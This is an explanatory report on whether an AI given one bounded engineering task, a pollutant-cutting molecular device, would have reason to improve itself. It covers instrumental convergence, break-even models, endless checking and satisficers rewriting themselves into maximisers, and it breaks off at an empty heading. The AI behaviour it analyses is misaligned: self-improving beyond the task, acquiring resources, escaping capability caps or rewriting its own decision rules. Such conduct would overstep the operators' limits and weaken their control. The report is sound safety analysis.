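# Whether an AI given one bounded scientific task would still have reason to improve itself

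## The question: one hard task and an AI that could improve itself

A bounded task is a goal that an AI can meet as fully as possible within a limited region and with limited time and effort. Designing one molecular machine is an example. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that a laboratory asks an AI to design a protein-sized device that catches a particular pollutant in water and cuts it into two harmless pieces. The laboratory wants a file containing the device's structure, a way to make it and evidence that it will work. The task ends when that file is good enough, and the laboratory does not want a second device or a better one next year.

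The job is also very hard, so we assume it requires a science AI, meaning an AI able to do original research or engineering at or beyond the level of leading human experts. A system that good at engineering could probably do some engineering on itself. It might finish the design sooner if it first wrote better software for its own use, rented more computers, or built a more capable AI and gave it the work. Writers on AI safety have long argued that almost any capable agent would have a reason to take such steps, whatever its goal. But their favourite examples are goals that can always be pursued further, such as playing ever better chess. The argument may not hold for a goal that can be completed, and some plans for using powerful AI safely depend on whether it does.

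### Why anyone would ask for so little

The owner of such a system could ask it for almost anything, so a request for just one device needs explaining. The explanation comes largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He set it out clearly in a written debate in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher. Yudkowsky's forecast was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. He expected that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many groups would have it, and someone would increase a system's power until it destroyed the world. He concluded that one of the early groups would have to use its AI before then to stop the others.

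This is a pivotal act, one large action with an AI's help that prevents others from causing a catastrophe with AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is a swarm of self-replicating nanosystems that melts every GPU, the type of chip most AI runs on. He uses the example to show roughly how much power a pivotal act takes, not as a proposal. He says he has a more manageable act in mind but doesn't name it.

*Pivotal act*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, uses a wider definition but requires that the action make a large positive difference a billion years later. Curing cancer would not qualify, nor would proving the Riemann hypothesis. Copying fifty researchers into computers and running them ten thousand times faster would qualify, because they could then work without hurry on a problem that everyone else has to rush. A limited AI that designs nanotechnology qualifies only if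 the design gives the AI's operators a direct route to something equally decisive. The pollutant cutter does not qualify, but it resembles the pivotal designs in the respect that matters for self-improvement, since a very capable system has to work hard on it and then has nothing left to do.

The reason to limit the AI to one job is that, as Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *Minimality principle*, any extra power in the first AGI brings extra danger. He concluded that its builders should choose the least dangerous plan that does what they need. He judged a plan's danger more by the kind of thinking it demands from the AI than by how alarming its physical steps look. Molecular engineering does fairly well by this measure. Yudkowsky told Ngo that having a superintelligence work on "engineering nanosystems" would be lethally dangerous, but still less dangerous than having it write AI code or model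 human psychology in great detail.

Operators might choose a molecular engineering task to keep their system away from AI code, but the system will work on AI code anyway if it concludes that a better AI is the quickest way to a molecular machine. Limiting the task would then not limit the system's abilities. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*, considered the incentive to self-improve "very strong" and expected an AGI, by default, to search for ways around simple blocks. Capping an AGI's abilities therefore requires a way to remove the incentive itself. One candidate is a known-algorithm agent, an AI that runs on methods its builders understand and does not substantially change them.

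Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* asks for an AGI that can carry out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task" without killing a large part of humanity. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* objects to this kind of pivotal act and argues for spreading the work over many institutions, because a laboratory that planned to act alone would create a worse dynamic with other laboratories and with militaries. This dispute is about who should act. The question of self-improvement doesn't depend on it, because a chemical company could ask for the same device for purely commercial reasons.

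### The general thesis

The argument that almost any goal favours self-improvement goes back to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and that self-improvement is one of them. His argument doesn't depend on what the agent's goals are. If an agent can alter its own software or hardware, some of the possible changes would help it reach its goals. Such a change would keep helping over the agent's entire future, so its total benefit can be huge, and the agent has a strong motive to look for it.

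The website of Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro's company, gives the example of a robot that cares only about chess. More efficient algorithms make for better chess, so the robot would want to study computer science and compiler design. It would also want to understand its hardware, and then to build improved physical versions of itself. There is always more chess to play, so an improvement can keep helping the robot for its "entire future". The designer of the pollutant cutter has only one file to deliver, so the benefit of any improvement has to outweigh the effort of making it before the delivery date.

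Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis is roughly that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. The agent has an instrumental incentive to pursue each of these, which means it has a reason to pursue them because they help it reach another goal, not because it wants them for their own sake. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to driving, where people have all sorts of destinations but nearly everyone has to stop for fuel sometimes. The comparison is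 good, but an obvious reply is that a driver on a short trip may not need to stop.

Bostrom saw at least part of that reply. He noted that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. If knowledge and intelligence take time, effort or storage, an agent might prefer to have less of them. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. He also wrote that a rational agent would put a *very high* value on cognitive enhancement at least when its final goals are "fairly unbounded" and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. An AI with one device to design does not meet the condition about goals. Under the founding statement of the thesis, such an agent has a reason to improve itself where improvement is useful and takes few resources, but how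 strong that reason is remains open.

Later summaries tend to drop the qualification. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, call self-improvement an instrumental goal of "almost any AGI", and the exceptions they mention mostly involve other agents reacting to what an agent wants. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* is more careful. It considers a very large collection of simply described goals and counts a strategy as convergent if the best plans for at least 90 per cent of them would use it, though the figure is admittedly arbitrary. The thesis is then a claim about most goals, and any particular goal could be an exception. Arbital names a likely exception in the case of resources. An agent that counts its own impact as a drawback, and has only goals that it can satisfy with bounded effort in a bounded region, should take no more than the task needs. However,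 someone would have to build such an agent on purpose, and if the attempt failed, the agent would by default seek more resources than the task needs.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine the instrumental convergence thesis. He found that even an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards some kinds of choice, but not towards most of the means on Bostrom's list, including self-improvement. If he is right, there is less reason to presume that an AI with a bounded task would improve itself than the literature usually assumes.

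### What counts as improvement

Self-improvement, as the word is used from here on, is any step by which an agent raises its own later ability. That takes in a lot. The AI with the pollutant cutter to design has at least seven options, listed here roughly from the shallowest to the deepest:

1. It can think longer, and spend more computing time on each candidate structure. This hardly counts, since the agent itself stays as it was.
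2. It can write tools, such as a faster simulator of how the device folds.
3. It can run copies of itself and give each copy a part of the problem.
4. It can get more hardware, by asking for it, renting it or taking it.
5. It can retrain itself, for example on the results of its own folding experiments, so that its later guesses are better.
6. It can redesign its own algorithms, and so change how it learns or searches.
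7. It can build a successor, a separate AI system that carries on or takes over its work.

The order is not strict. A successor might be a modest program that only folds proteins, and a very good simulator might contribute more than a retrained agent.

Defenders of the thesis usually use "self-improvement" to mean everything on the list. Omohundro's chess robot works on its algorithms, its hardware and its own replacement. Bostrom covers the same steps under separate headings, with better reasoning under cognitive enhancement, faster algorithms under technology, and more computers under resources. Others use the term more narrowly. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind reserved "true self-improvement" for a system that can fundamentally change its own design. He put software updates and upgrades to processor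 and memory in a milder category (Creighton, 2019, *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*). Critics generally address the more radical forms. Lawfare's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* targets the explosive cycle, in which each improved system improves itself again until humans cannot hope to control it.

Because of this difference in usage, the two sides can end up arguing about different things. It is easy to show that an AI with a molecule to design has a reason to write a better simulator. Human chemists write simulators all the time, and nobody worries about them. The outcomes people fear come from redesigned algorithms and successors, and a good argument for the simulator does not apply to those. They require more resources and take longer to produce a benefit, and the agent may not be able to tell beforehand whether they will work.

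### Who does the choosing

People also use "self-improvement" for processes the AI doesn't choose, such as ordinary training. Kumar pointed out that a machine-learning system gets better at its task while it trains, and that this is a kind of self-improvement. But the people who run the training decided on it, rather than the system choosing it as a means to a goal.

Humans can also ask an AI to improve AI. In 2026, AI companies have their models write code and run experiments for the next generation of models, and a model that does this work is doing what its users asked. Everitt and colleagues report a suggestion by the engineer Eric Drexler that AI tools could take over more and more of AI development, and that the process as a whole could become superhumanly intelligent without containing a goal-driven agent. The companies' work shows that a capable system can improve an AI, but it shows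 very little about whether the same system would do so unasked as a step toward making a pollutant cutter.

The remaining case, and the only one at issue, is an AI that chooses to improve itself. The laboratory asks for a device without mentioning AI research, and the AI decides to work on itself first because it expects to produce the device sooner, better or more reliably that way. This requires an AI that selects means to an end, and Ngo was not convinced that a science AI has to do that. He suggested that a system that had learned mainly to make predictions might understand the world better than people do and still lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that these abilities have more in common than they seem to, just as a system trained to drive red cars well can also drive blue ones. Their disagreement is unresolved. The rest of the inquiry is about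 what a science AI would have reason to do if, as Yudkowsky argued, it does select means to an end.

### The claim

This report tests the claim that an agent whose only goal is to complete one hard, bounded scientific or engineering task has, by default, most reason to improve itself along the way.

"Most reason" is stronger than "some reason". An agent has some reason to improve itself if doing so would help with the device at all, which is nearly always true for a hard enough device. But an option that helps can still be worse than another. In Arbital's example, a traveller who wants to get to San Francisco can buy a plane ticket for $20,000. The ticket would help, but it is a poor choice if somebody else sells one for $400. An agent has most reason to improve itself only if its best plan with the improvement beats its best plan without it, after accounting for the resources the improvement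 uses. The best plan without it is often to start designing the device.

Whether the agent will improve itself is a further question. It has to notice the option, and according to Arbital, this requires understanding that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more when it runs on more resources. Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be better at recognising such reasons, but he warned that recognising a reason does not necessarily make an agent's behaviour easy to predict. An agent that knows it has most reason to improve itself may still lack the access or skill to do it.

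## When improving first pays for a single task

The case for improving first has four premises. For the pollutant cutter, they are:

1. The design is hard for the AI as it stands, so the work will take a long time.
2. The AI has an improvement within reach that would speed up the work.
3. The improvement takes less time than it saves on the rest of the design.
4. The AI has no better way to use that time.

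If all four are true, the AI has most reason to improve itself before it starts on the design. If any one of them is false, the argument fails. An AI that could finish the file this afternoon has almost nothing to gain from being faster. An AI with no improvement in reach has to start work as it is. An improvement that takes longer than it saves would make the laboratory wait longer for its device. If something else would save even more time, the AI has some reason to improve itself but more reason to do the other thing. For example, it might do better to buy a protein-folding simulator from a software company than to spend months rewriting its own search algorithm.

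There is a fairly good case that improvements are achievable. *The Problem*, a public statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that people can redesign a digital system quickly, and that giving an AI ten times the computing power can be as simple as connecting ten times as many GPUs. Whether an improvement is worth making for one task depends on how long it takes to make and how much time it saves.

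### The break-even test

Suppose the task would take the AI W days at its present speed. An improvement takes c days to make and multiplies the AI's speed by k. Without the improvement, the AI finishes on day W. With it, the AI spends c days improving itself and then W/k days on the task. Improving first is quicker when c + W/k is less than W, which is the same as

c < W(1 − 1/k).

The right-hand side is the time that the improvement saves on the task. This comparison is the break-even test.

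Suppose the pollutant-cutting AI would need 1,000 days for its task, but could first spend 100 days doubling its speed. The task would then take 500 days, so the AI would finish on day 600. If the task took only one day, the same improvement would save half a day and still take 100 days to make. With these numbers, improving first lets the AI finish sooner only if the task would otherwise take more than 200 days.

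A stronger improvement lowers the break-even point, but never below the time spent on the improvement. If the AI could become ten times faster for the same 100 days, improving first would save time only on tasks longer than about 111 days. Even an improvement that made the task instantaneous would not save time on a task of 99 days. A weak improvement can fail to save time even on a long task. A ten per cent speed-up saves about 91 days on a 1,000-day task, which is less than the 100 days spent on the improvement.

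All of this assumes the improvement will succeed. If the AI has to spend the 100 days before it finds out, a doubling of speed is worth trying on the 1,000-day task only if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. A better simulator would easily meet that threshold, but a complete redesign of the AI's own algorithms might not. An improvement might also succeed but leave the AI with a different goal. Lawfare published an argument that AIs would avoid self-improvement because more capable systems could be a danger to them.

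The AI may not know how long the task will take, either. Suppose, again for illustration, that the design has a 90 per cent chance of taking 50 days and a 10 per cent chance of taking 5,000. Improving first reduces the expected total from 545 days to 372.5, so the improvement passes the break-even test. But the AI can reduce the expected total further, to 307.5 days, by working on the design for 50 days and improving itself only if the design is still unfinished. The AI should therefore start with the chemistry, even though the task is hard on average and improving first would be faster on average than not improving at all.

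The test ranks plans only by how soon they finish the job. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues more generally that reality determines the trade-offs between plans, while which plan an agent picks depends on how it chooses. An AI that cared mostly about reliability would have to compare chances of success instead of completion times, and a deadline would change the comparison again.

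### Repeated rounds

After one improvement, the AI could look for another. Suppose each round doubles its speed but takes twice as much work as the round before. If the original AI does one unit of work a day, the rounds take 100, 200, 400 and 800 units. But the AI is also twice as fast at the start of each new round, so every round takes 100 days.

| Rounds of improvement | Days spent improving | Days spent on the task | Total days |
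|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| 2 | 200 | 250 | 450 |
| 3 | 300 | 125 | 425 |
| 4 | 400 | 62.5 | 462.5 |

The AI should stop after three rounds. It then has 125 days of work left, and another doubling would take 100 days but save only 62.5. Each improvement shortens the remaining work, so the next one saves less.

In this model, a bounded task gives the AI a bounded incentive to improve itself, but that incentive grows with the task's difficulty and can be large. If the design took 10,000 days instead of 1,000, the AI would do best to go through six rounds, ending up 64 times as fast as it began, compared with eight times for the easier design. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. One proof is a bounded task, but nobody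 knows how much work it needs. People will want a science AI mainly for very hard tasks, so they will tend to give it the tasks that provide the most reason to improve.

The result also depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose every round took 100 units of work, instead of twice as much as the last. The rounds would then take 100 days, 50 days, 25 days and so on, and each would save more time than it took. The total would fall from 600 days to 400, then 300, then 250, and would keep falling toward 200 days. The AI would never reach a point where it should stop improving itself, even though its task is finite. In practice something would stop it. For example, if each round also needed one day of testing that no speed-up could shorten, the AI should stop after eight rounds, when it would be 256 times as fast as at the start.

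So the finite task limits how many days the AI can save, but the AI's capability is limited only if improvements get harder to make. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* gives some theoretical support for expecting diminishing returns. It analyses a method in which a model produces answers, keeps the ones that earn a reward and trains on them. A better model gets more usable answers from each round, which helps it improve further for a while, but eventually the improvement levels off. This result covers only one training method. An AI that could invent new methods might switch to another when the first one levelled off, and we don't know how quickly new methods would become harder to find.

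### Astronomers who waited for faster computers

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues did this calculation for a real decision in their 1999 paper *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They asked whether an astronomer with a long computation to run and a fixed budget should buy a computer now or wait for a faster one. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound.

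The astronomers assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law. Someone who waits s months can then buy a computer that is 2^(s/18) times as fast. In the terms of the break-even test, the cost is s months and the speed-up k is 2^(s/18). If the calculation would take N months on today's computer, waiting and starting now finish at the same time when

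N = s / (1 − 2^(−s/18)).

An astronomer with a calculation that would take about 40 months could start immediately, or wait two years, buy a new computer and finish at roughly the same time.

Waiting never helps with a calculation shorter than about 26 months. A month of waiting makes the next computer about 4 per cent faster, which saves less than a month on a short calculation. The best time to start a longer calculation is when computers have become fast enough to finish it in about 26 months. A calculation that would take 41.2 months on today's computer should start after a year, and it will then finish 3.25 months earlier than if it had started at once. Similarly, the AI in the example of repeated rounds should keep improving until it has less than 200 days of work left at its current speed.

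The 18-month doubling time no longer holds. *Simulations* (2012) gives an equivalent formula under the heading "When not to compute", and states that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) predicts that growth will continue but gradually slow. If doubling took 36 months, waiting would help only with calculations longer than about 52 months.

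The astronomers only had to wait for faster computers, which the chip industry was going to make anyway, whereas the AI in the example has to make its improvements itself. But it may also be able to wait for other people's improvements, or work on the design now and move to better hardware when that arrives. Either could be a better use of its time than working on itself.

### The quart of milk

*Instrumental Divergence*, the later version of Gallow's paper on instrumental convergence, describes a task for which self-improvement makes no sense. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Sia doesn't need a better mind, advanced technology or your atoms, and pursuing any of them would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

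The milk and the molecular machine are both bounded tasks, but the break-even test explains why self-improvement is more likely to help with the machine. If the trip to the store takes an hour, no improvement that takes more than an hour can help. The machine takes years, so there is much more time to save. The milk case shows that the argument for self-improvement does not apply to every goal, but it gives no reason to think the argument fails for bounded tasks in general. The milk case also depends on Sia wanting to deliver the milk *as soon as possible*. If speed did not matter, Sia might use the extra time to make the delivery more certain, or keep checking after the milk had arrived.

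The milk case is part of a wider argument in which Gallow distinguishes between things that would be valuable to have and things that it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him reach his goals, but he won't try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. He thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that intelligence and resources would be useful to the claim that an agent will probably seek them. Thorstad (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The break-even test separates the two, because k measures how useful the improvement would be and c measures what it would take to get it.

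Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligence would face much smaller drawbacks than we would in getting resources and improving itself. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are small is assuming something about what the agent wants. This answer is good if we know nothing about the agent's goals, but it is weaker for the pollutant cutter, because we have stipulated its goal and can count the days these steps would take.

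Another problem with the reply is that a more capable AI may also do the task faster. If an AI becomes ten times faster at everything, it can make the improvement in 10 days instead of 100 and design the device in 100 days instead of 1,000. Both sides of the break-even test shrink by the same factor, so the AI has no more reason to improve itself than before. It has more reason only if its ability to improve itself has grown more than its ability to do the task.

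Gallow gets his result about randomly selected desires by assigning each possible outcome an independent random value, with the same average for every outcome. For any two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. When Sia has more than two options, it is somewhat more likely to choose the ones with predictable results. Gallow thinks this counts slightly against self-improvement, because Sia can't know what it will choose to do once it has a better mind. But Sia also tends to prefer actions that leave it with more choices later. When a reader asked about a case where these two tendencies conflict, Gallow said he had no idea which would be stronger.

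He told another critic that his theory of rational choice is standard, and that objections should target how he spreads probabilities over Sia's desires. One good objection is that an agent that wants a working pollutant cutter will probably value a nearly identical one almost as much, so the values it gives to different outcomes are not independent. More importantly, the laboratory has asked for a particular device, not a random goal. Self-improvement could be the fastest way to design that device even if it were a bad idea for most random goals.

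### What the theorems about resources imply

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to prove a version of Omohundro's thesis mathematically. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region and divides its resources among the regions. Actions can use up resources or produce them. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows a plan that maximizes the sum of these values.

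The theorems are about a "cheap lunch", a way of acting in one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces some extra ones. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually return the energy it took to make them. Suppose a region the agent doesn't care about contains a cheap lunch, and the agent can take it without disturbing an otherwise optimal plan. Then at least one optimal plan includes taking resources from that region. If the extra resources would also let the agent achieve something better than it could without them, *every* optimal plan does. The same is true of a region the agent cares about a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

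*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that extra options can't make an agent's best plan worse, as long as the old options are still available and adding the new ones has no downside. It adds that getting resources in the real world takes time and may provoke a response from others, so we have to count those downsides too.

Now suppose this agent has to design the pollutant cutter, and the final state is worth 1 if it contains a good enough file and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent can be sure of producing the file with the resources it has, it can already reach the highest possible value, so extra resources can't help and the stronger theorem doesn't apply. Taking them wouldn't harm the goal either, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not specify how their agent chooses between equally good plans. If the agent can't produce the file without more resources, but could with resources from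 a cheap lunch, every optimal plan takes some. As in the break-even test, the answer depends on how hard the task is for the agent as it stands.

The theorems also don't imply that the agent would take everything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate them with a toy universe made of bits, in which the agent can destroy a bit to get one unit of energy and use that unit to change a 0 somewhere else into a 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s to use the energy on, it destroys all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. But if it cared about only one region, and that region contained just three 0s, it would need only three units of energy and would have no reason to destroy more bits after that.

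Another limitation is that this model doesn't penalize delay. Only the final state counts, so a plan that spends a century gathering resources is as good as one that finishes tomorrow if both end in the same state. The agent can therefore take time to improve itself, but it gains nothing from extra speed, so an improvement helps only if it makes success possible or more likely.

The theorems do not really address self-improvement, because the agent in the model always finds an optimal plan and so could not benefit from thinking better. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that "intelligence enhancement" is awkward to analyse in their model, because they treat the agent as separate from the universe it acts in. They suggest a rough way to represent extra computing power, which is to let an agent that can normally act only once every hundred turns act more often if it has certain resources.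 They leave agents with limited reasoning to future research, and suggest that such agents might have their own incentives to acquire computing power or become more rational.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the results plausible but not very new because, he says, we already knew that an agent which cares nothing for humanity would not treat it well. He mainly objects that the theorems don't establish that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. For the pollutant cutter, the assumption of perfect planning is the more serious limitation. A science AI that already knew the best way to design the device would have finished the hardest part of the job. A real one has to search for the design, and a better mind might make the search much shorter. The theorems provide no estimate of how much shorter, or of what building the better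 mind would require.

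## Goals that can be finished, and the doubt that remains

If an agent were certain of producing the pollutant cutter's file with the resources it already had, it would gain nothing from more computers or a better mind. But a real agent is never completely certain, because it may have made a mistake in the chemistry or its simulator may have a bug. Greater intelligence would nearly always help it find out. A finishable goal can remove the reason for self-improvement only if the agent at some point treats the goal as finished.

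This report has so far used "bounded task" as Yudkowsky defines it in Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, where the most important words are "as fully as possible". An AI can satisfy almost any goal fairly well with limited effort, but a task can be completed to the point where nothing more would improve the result. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task, because one more paperclip is always an improvement. The pollutant cutter looks like a task, but so does Yudkowsky's example of filling a cauldron.

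### The broomstick and the cauldron

In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring in water until the workshop floods. Yudkowsky supposes that Mickey set a deadline of 1pm and that the broomstick is an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent gives every possible outcome a score, called its utility, and chooses the plan with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Here the score is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by the deadline, and 0 otherwise.

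This seems to meet every part of the definition. The cauldron takes up a small region, and nothing after 1pm counts. An overflowing cauldron scores no better than one that is nine-tenths full, and a few buckets of water should be enough to reach the highest possible score.

However, the broomstick has to choose between plans, and it can't be certain what any plan will lead to. The expected utility of a plan is

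1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full),

so the best plan is the one that makes a full cauldron most probable. Suppose the cauldron already looks full. The broomstick's camera might be faulty, or its memory might be wrong, so the probability is slightly less than 1. Another bucket would raise it a little. It would still be less than 1, so yet another bucket would help too. Yudkowsky is relying here on Cromwell's Rule, a principle that tells a reasoner never to be absolutely certain about a matter of fact. There can then be an endless series of plans, each taking more effort than the one before and each slightly better by the broomstick's own standard. The broomstick therefore uses as much effort as it can.

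The same thing can happen with the pollutant cutter. An AI that is 99 per cent sure of its design can run a second simulation. Then it can write an independent simulator, in case the first one had a bug, and rent more computers to run both. Eventually, the best way to find the remaining mistakes may be to build a better mind than the one that made them. The break-even test doesn't rule this out, because the score doesn't depend on how long the work takes. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes the extreme case, where an agent that could always slightly improve its prospects by using a little more energy would have a reason to use up all the energy in the universe.

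### A million paperclips

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips and then stop. Bostrom argued that it might not stop, because a reasonable AI never gives exactly zero probability to having failed, so counting the paperclips again is worth more to it than doing nothing. He made exceptions for an AI with a special kind of motivation system and one whose goal penalizes plans with very wide effects on the world.

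His 2012 paper contains an earlier version with only 32 paperclips, quoted at length in *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the paper, he added that the agent would behave this way "if there were no relevant cost". Each test is worth much less than the one before, and the agent continues only because it has nothing better to do. This explains why people rarely have the problem. A chemist who has checked a structure three times has other projects and a life outside work. An AI with a single goal has no other use for its time, so giving it fewer goals can make it check for longer.

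One reader of the post thought that, after a few photographs of the paperclips, the machine would mostly be unsure whether they were what the user had meant, and that any reasonably good machine would ask. That makes sense for the pollutant cutter, since the laboratory decides what counts as good enough. But asking is only one more check, and another reader replied that a machine seeking maximal confidence would ask the user *and* do everything else. The problem can also arise without physical objects, since an AI calculating pi to ten decimal places can doubt its own arithmetic.

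A better reply is that programs don't check their work unless someone has programmed them to. A script for finding prime factors, for example, prints its answer and halts. Endless checking is therefore a problem for agents that choose each action by its expected utility, rather than for computers in general. An AI could be very good at chemistry without choosing its actions that way.

### What a deadline ends

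In Gallow's example, an agent called Sia must deliver milk as soon as possible, so it has no time to improve itself on the way to the store. One reply is that Sia would fetch the milk first and then might convert the Earth into computers to confirm that the milk had arrived. On this view, the goal of delivering milk "as soon as possible" leaves Sia prone to excessive checking, while delivering it "in the next ten minutes" mostly avoids the problem.

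The reply is right about what happens after the delivery. Checking is useful to Sia because, if the milk isn't there, Sia can still bring some. If the task has a ten-minute limit, Sia can't do anything about a missed delivery once the time is up, so checking would be pointless. Cromwell's Rule also excludes certainty about the time, so a maximiser with nothing else to care about might keep working in case the deadline hadn't passed. But even a very small penalty for working would outweigh that possibility.

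A deadline does much less to limit effort *before* it. Yudkowsky's broomstick had a deadline and still flooded the workshop. A deadline can even give an AI more reason to improve itself. Suppose the laboratory wants its file by day 1,000, and the AI wants to be as sure of the design as possible by then. As in the earlier example of repeated rounds, the design takes 1,000 days of work at the AI's original speed, and each round of improvement takes 100 days and doubles its speed. The AI spends any remaining time checking the design.

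An AI that wanted to finish as soon as possible would stop after three rounds. It would then have 575 days left for checking at eight times its original speed, equivalent to 4,600 days at the original speed. After eight rounds, it would have only about 196 days left, but at 256 times its original speed it could do the equivalent of 50,200 days of checking. A ninth round would allow the same amount of checking, and a tenth would leave no time for the design. So an AI that wants to be as sure as possible has a reason to go through eight or nine rounds.

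This assumes that self-improvement is safe for the project. If each round had a one in 1,000 chance of ruining the project, the AI would not risk a round to remove a doubt of one in 100,000. But it could finish the file and store it somewhere safe first, so that later rounds would put much less at risk.

Another proposal is to make the goal recur, for example by asking for exactly ten million paperclips every year. An AI that seized the planet's resources to recount this year's paperclips might provoke people into stopping it, and then it would miss next year's target. That may well be a good reason not to recount them endlessly. But a recurring goal also gives every improvement many more years to make up for the effort it took, so it is a poor choice for anyone who wants the AI not to improve itself.

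### Accepting a plan that is good enough

Yudkowsky's own fix is to have the broomstick accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, rather than look for the one with the highest. Here, that means at least a 95 per cent chance of a full cauldron. This approach is called satisficing. The broomstick can find a reasonably reliable plan, carry it out and do nothing more. Yudkowsky tentatively thinks this is finally a task, because once a plan meets the threshold, more laborious plans don't satisfy the rule any better.

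*A Little Puzzle about Termination* points out that the program halts when the agent's confidence passes 95 per cent, whether or not the agent knows that it has. This is a good answer to the objection that the doubt would return one level up, since the agent can't be certain that it is 95 per cent certain.

The threshold's effect on self-improvement depends on how good the other plans are. Suppose the pollutant-cutting AI has a 97 per cent chance of success if it starts on the chemistry now, and a 99.9 per cent chance if it improves itself first. A maximiser would improve itself. A satisficer with a 95 per cent threshold can accept either plan, so it no longer has most reason to improve itself. But if the chances are 80 per cent and 96 per cent, only the second plan meets the threshold, so the satisficer has to improve itself. The laboratory could lower the threshold to 75 per cent, if it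 is willing to accept a one in four chance of getting nothing. On a very hard task, the AI might not reach even that threshold without improving itself.

The threshold also doesn't rule out extravagant plans. Flooding the whole workshop is a very reliable way to fill a cauldron, so it passes the 95 per cent test as easily as a careful plan does. In the example with 97 and 99.9 per cent, the rule doesn't determine which plan the AI will carry out. That depends on which one it thinks of first, or on how its builders told it to break ties. A satisficer has to break ties far more often than a maximiser, so the tie-breaking rule may matter more than the threshold. One suggestion is to have the AI prefer doing nothing whenever that is acceptable, which would at least make it stop after delivering the file.

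### Why a satisficer might stop being one

An agent that can improve itself can also change how it makes decisions. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer has an easy way to meet its standard, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. Writing U for the agent's utility and E for its expected value, he claims that in general

E(U, if the agent is a maximiser) ≥ E(U, if the agent is a satisficer).

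A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one, so the maximiser does at least as well. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish the agent for being a maximiser. A satisficer with a complicated plan that would meet its standard could carry out the plan itself, or it could become a maximiser and let the maximiser do it. If rewriting itself is easy, becoming a maximiser may be less trouble.

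A reader called BruceyB described a case in which rewriting is the only acceptable choice. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she gets ten if she refuses. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine meets her standard, so her expected total is only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the nine and get ten, which raises the expected total to nine. Sally therefore meets her standard only if she becomes a maximiser before the show.

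If Sally could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, she could decide to refuse the nine without having to rewrite herself. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent would often act like a maximiser already. Another reader pointed out that it would still differ from a maximiser whenever several strategies met the standard, because it would still break ties in its original way.

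The title of Armstrong's post overstates his argument. If Sally's present way of deciding already met her standard, she would have no reason to change it. The argument shows only that she would have no reason *against* changing it, which is bad enough. As Yudkowsky puts it, a satisficer approves of its own way of thinking but also of other ways. For the pollutant cutter, a plan to build a better AI can therefore pass the 95 per cent test even if the better AI has no threshold. The original AI would have stopped when the file was good enough, but the new one might keep checking for as long as it could.

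One fix is to require the agent to *stay* above its threshold. Armstrong replied that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it was satisfied, since new information could only lower its confidence. That would be harmless if the AI had finished the file, but not if it was only confident that it would. He concluded that we should treat satisficers as no less dangerous than maximisers unless their builders have very carefully banned this kind of self-modification.

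### Putting a price on effort

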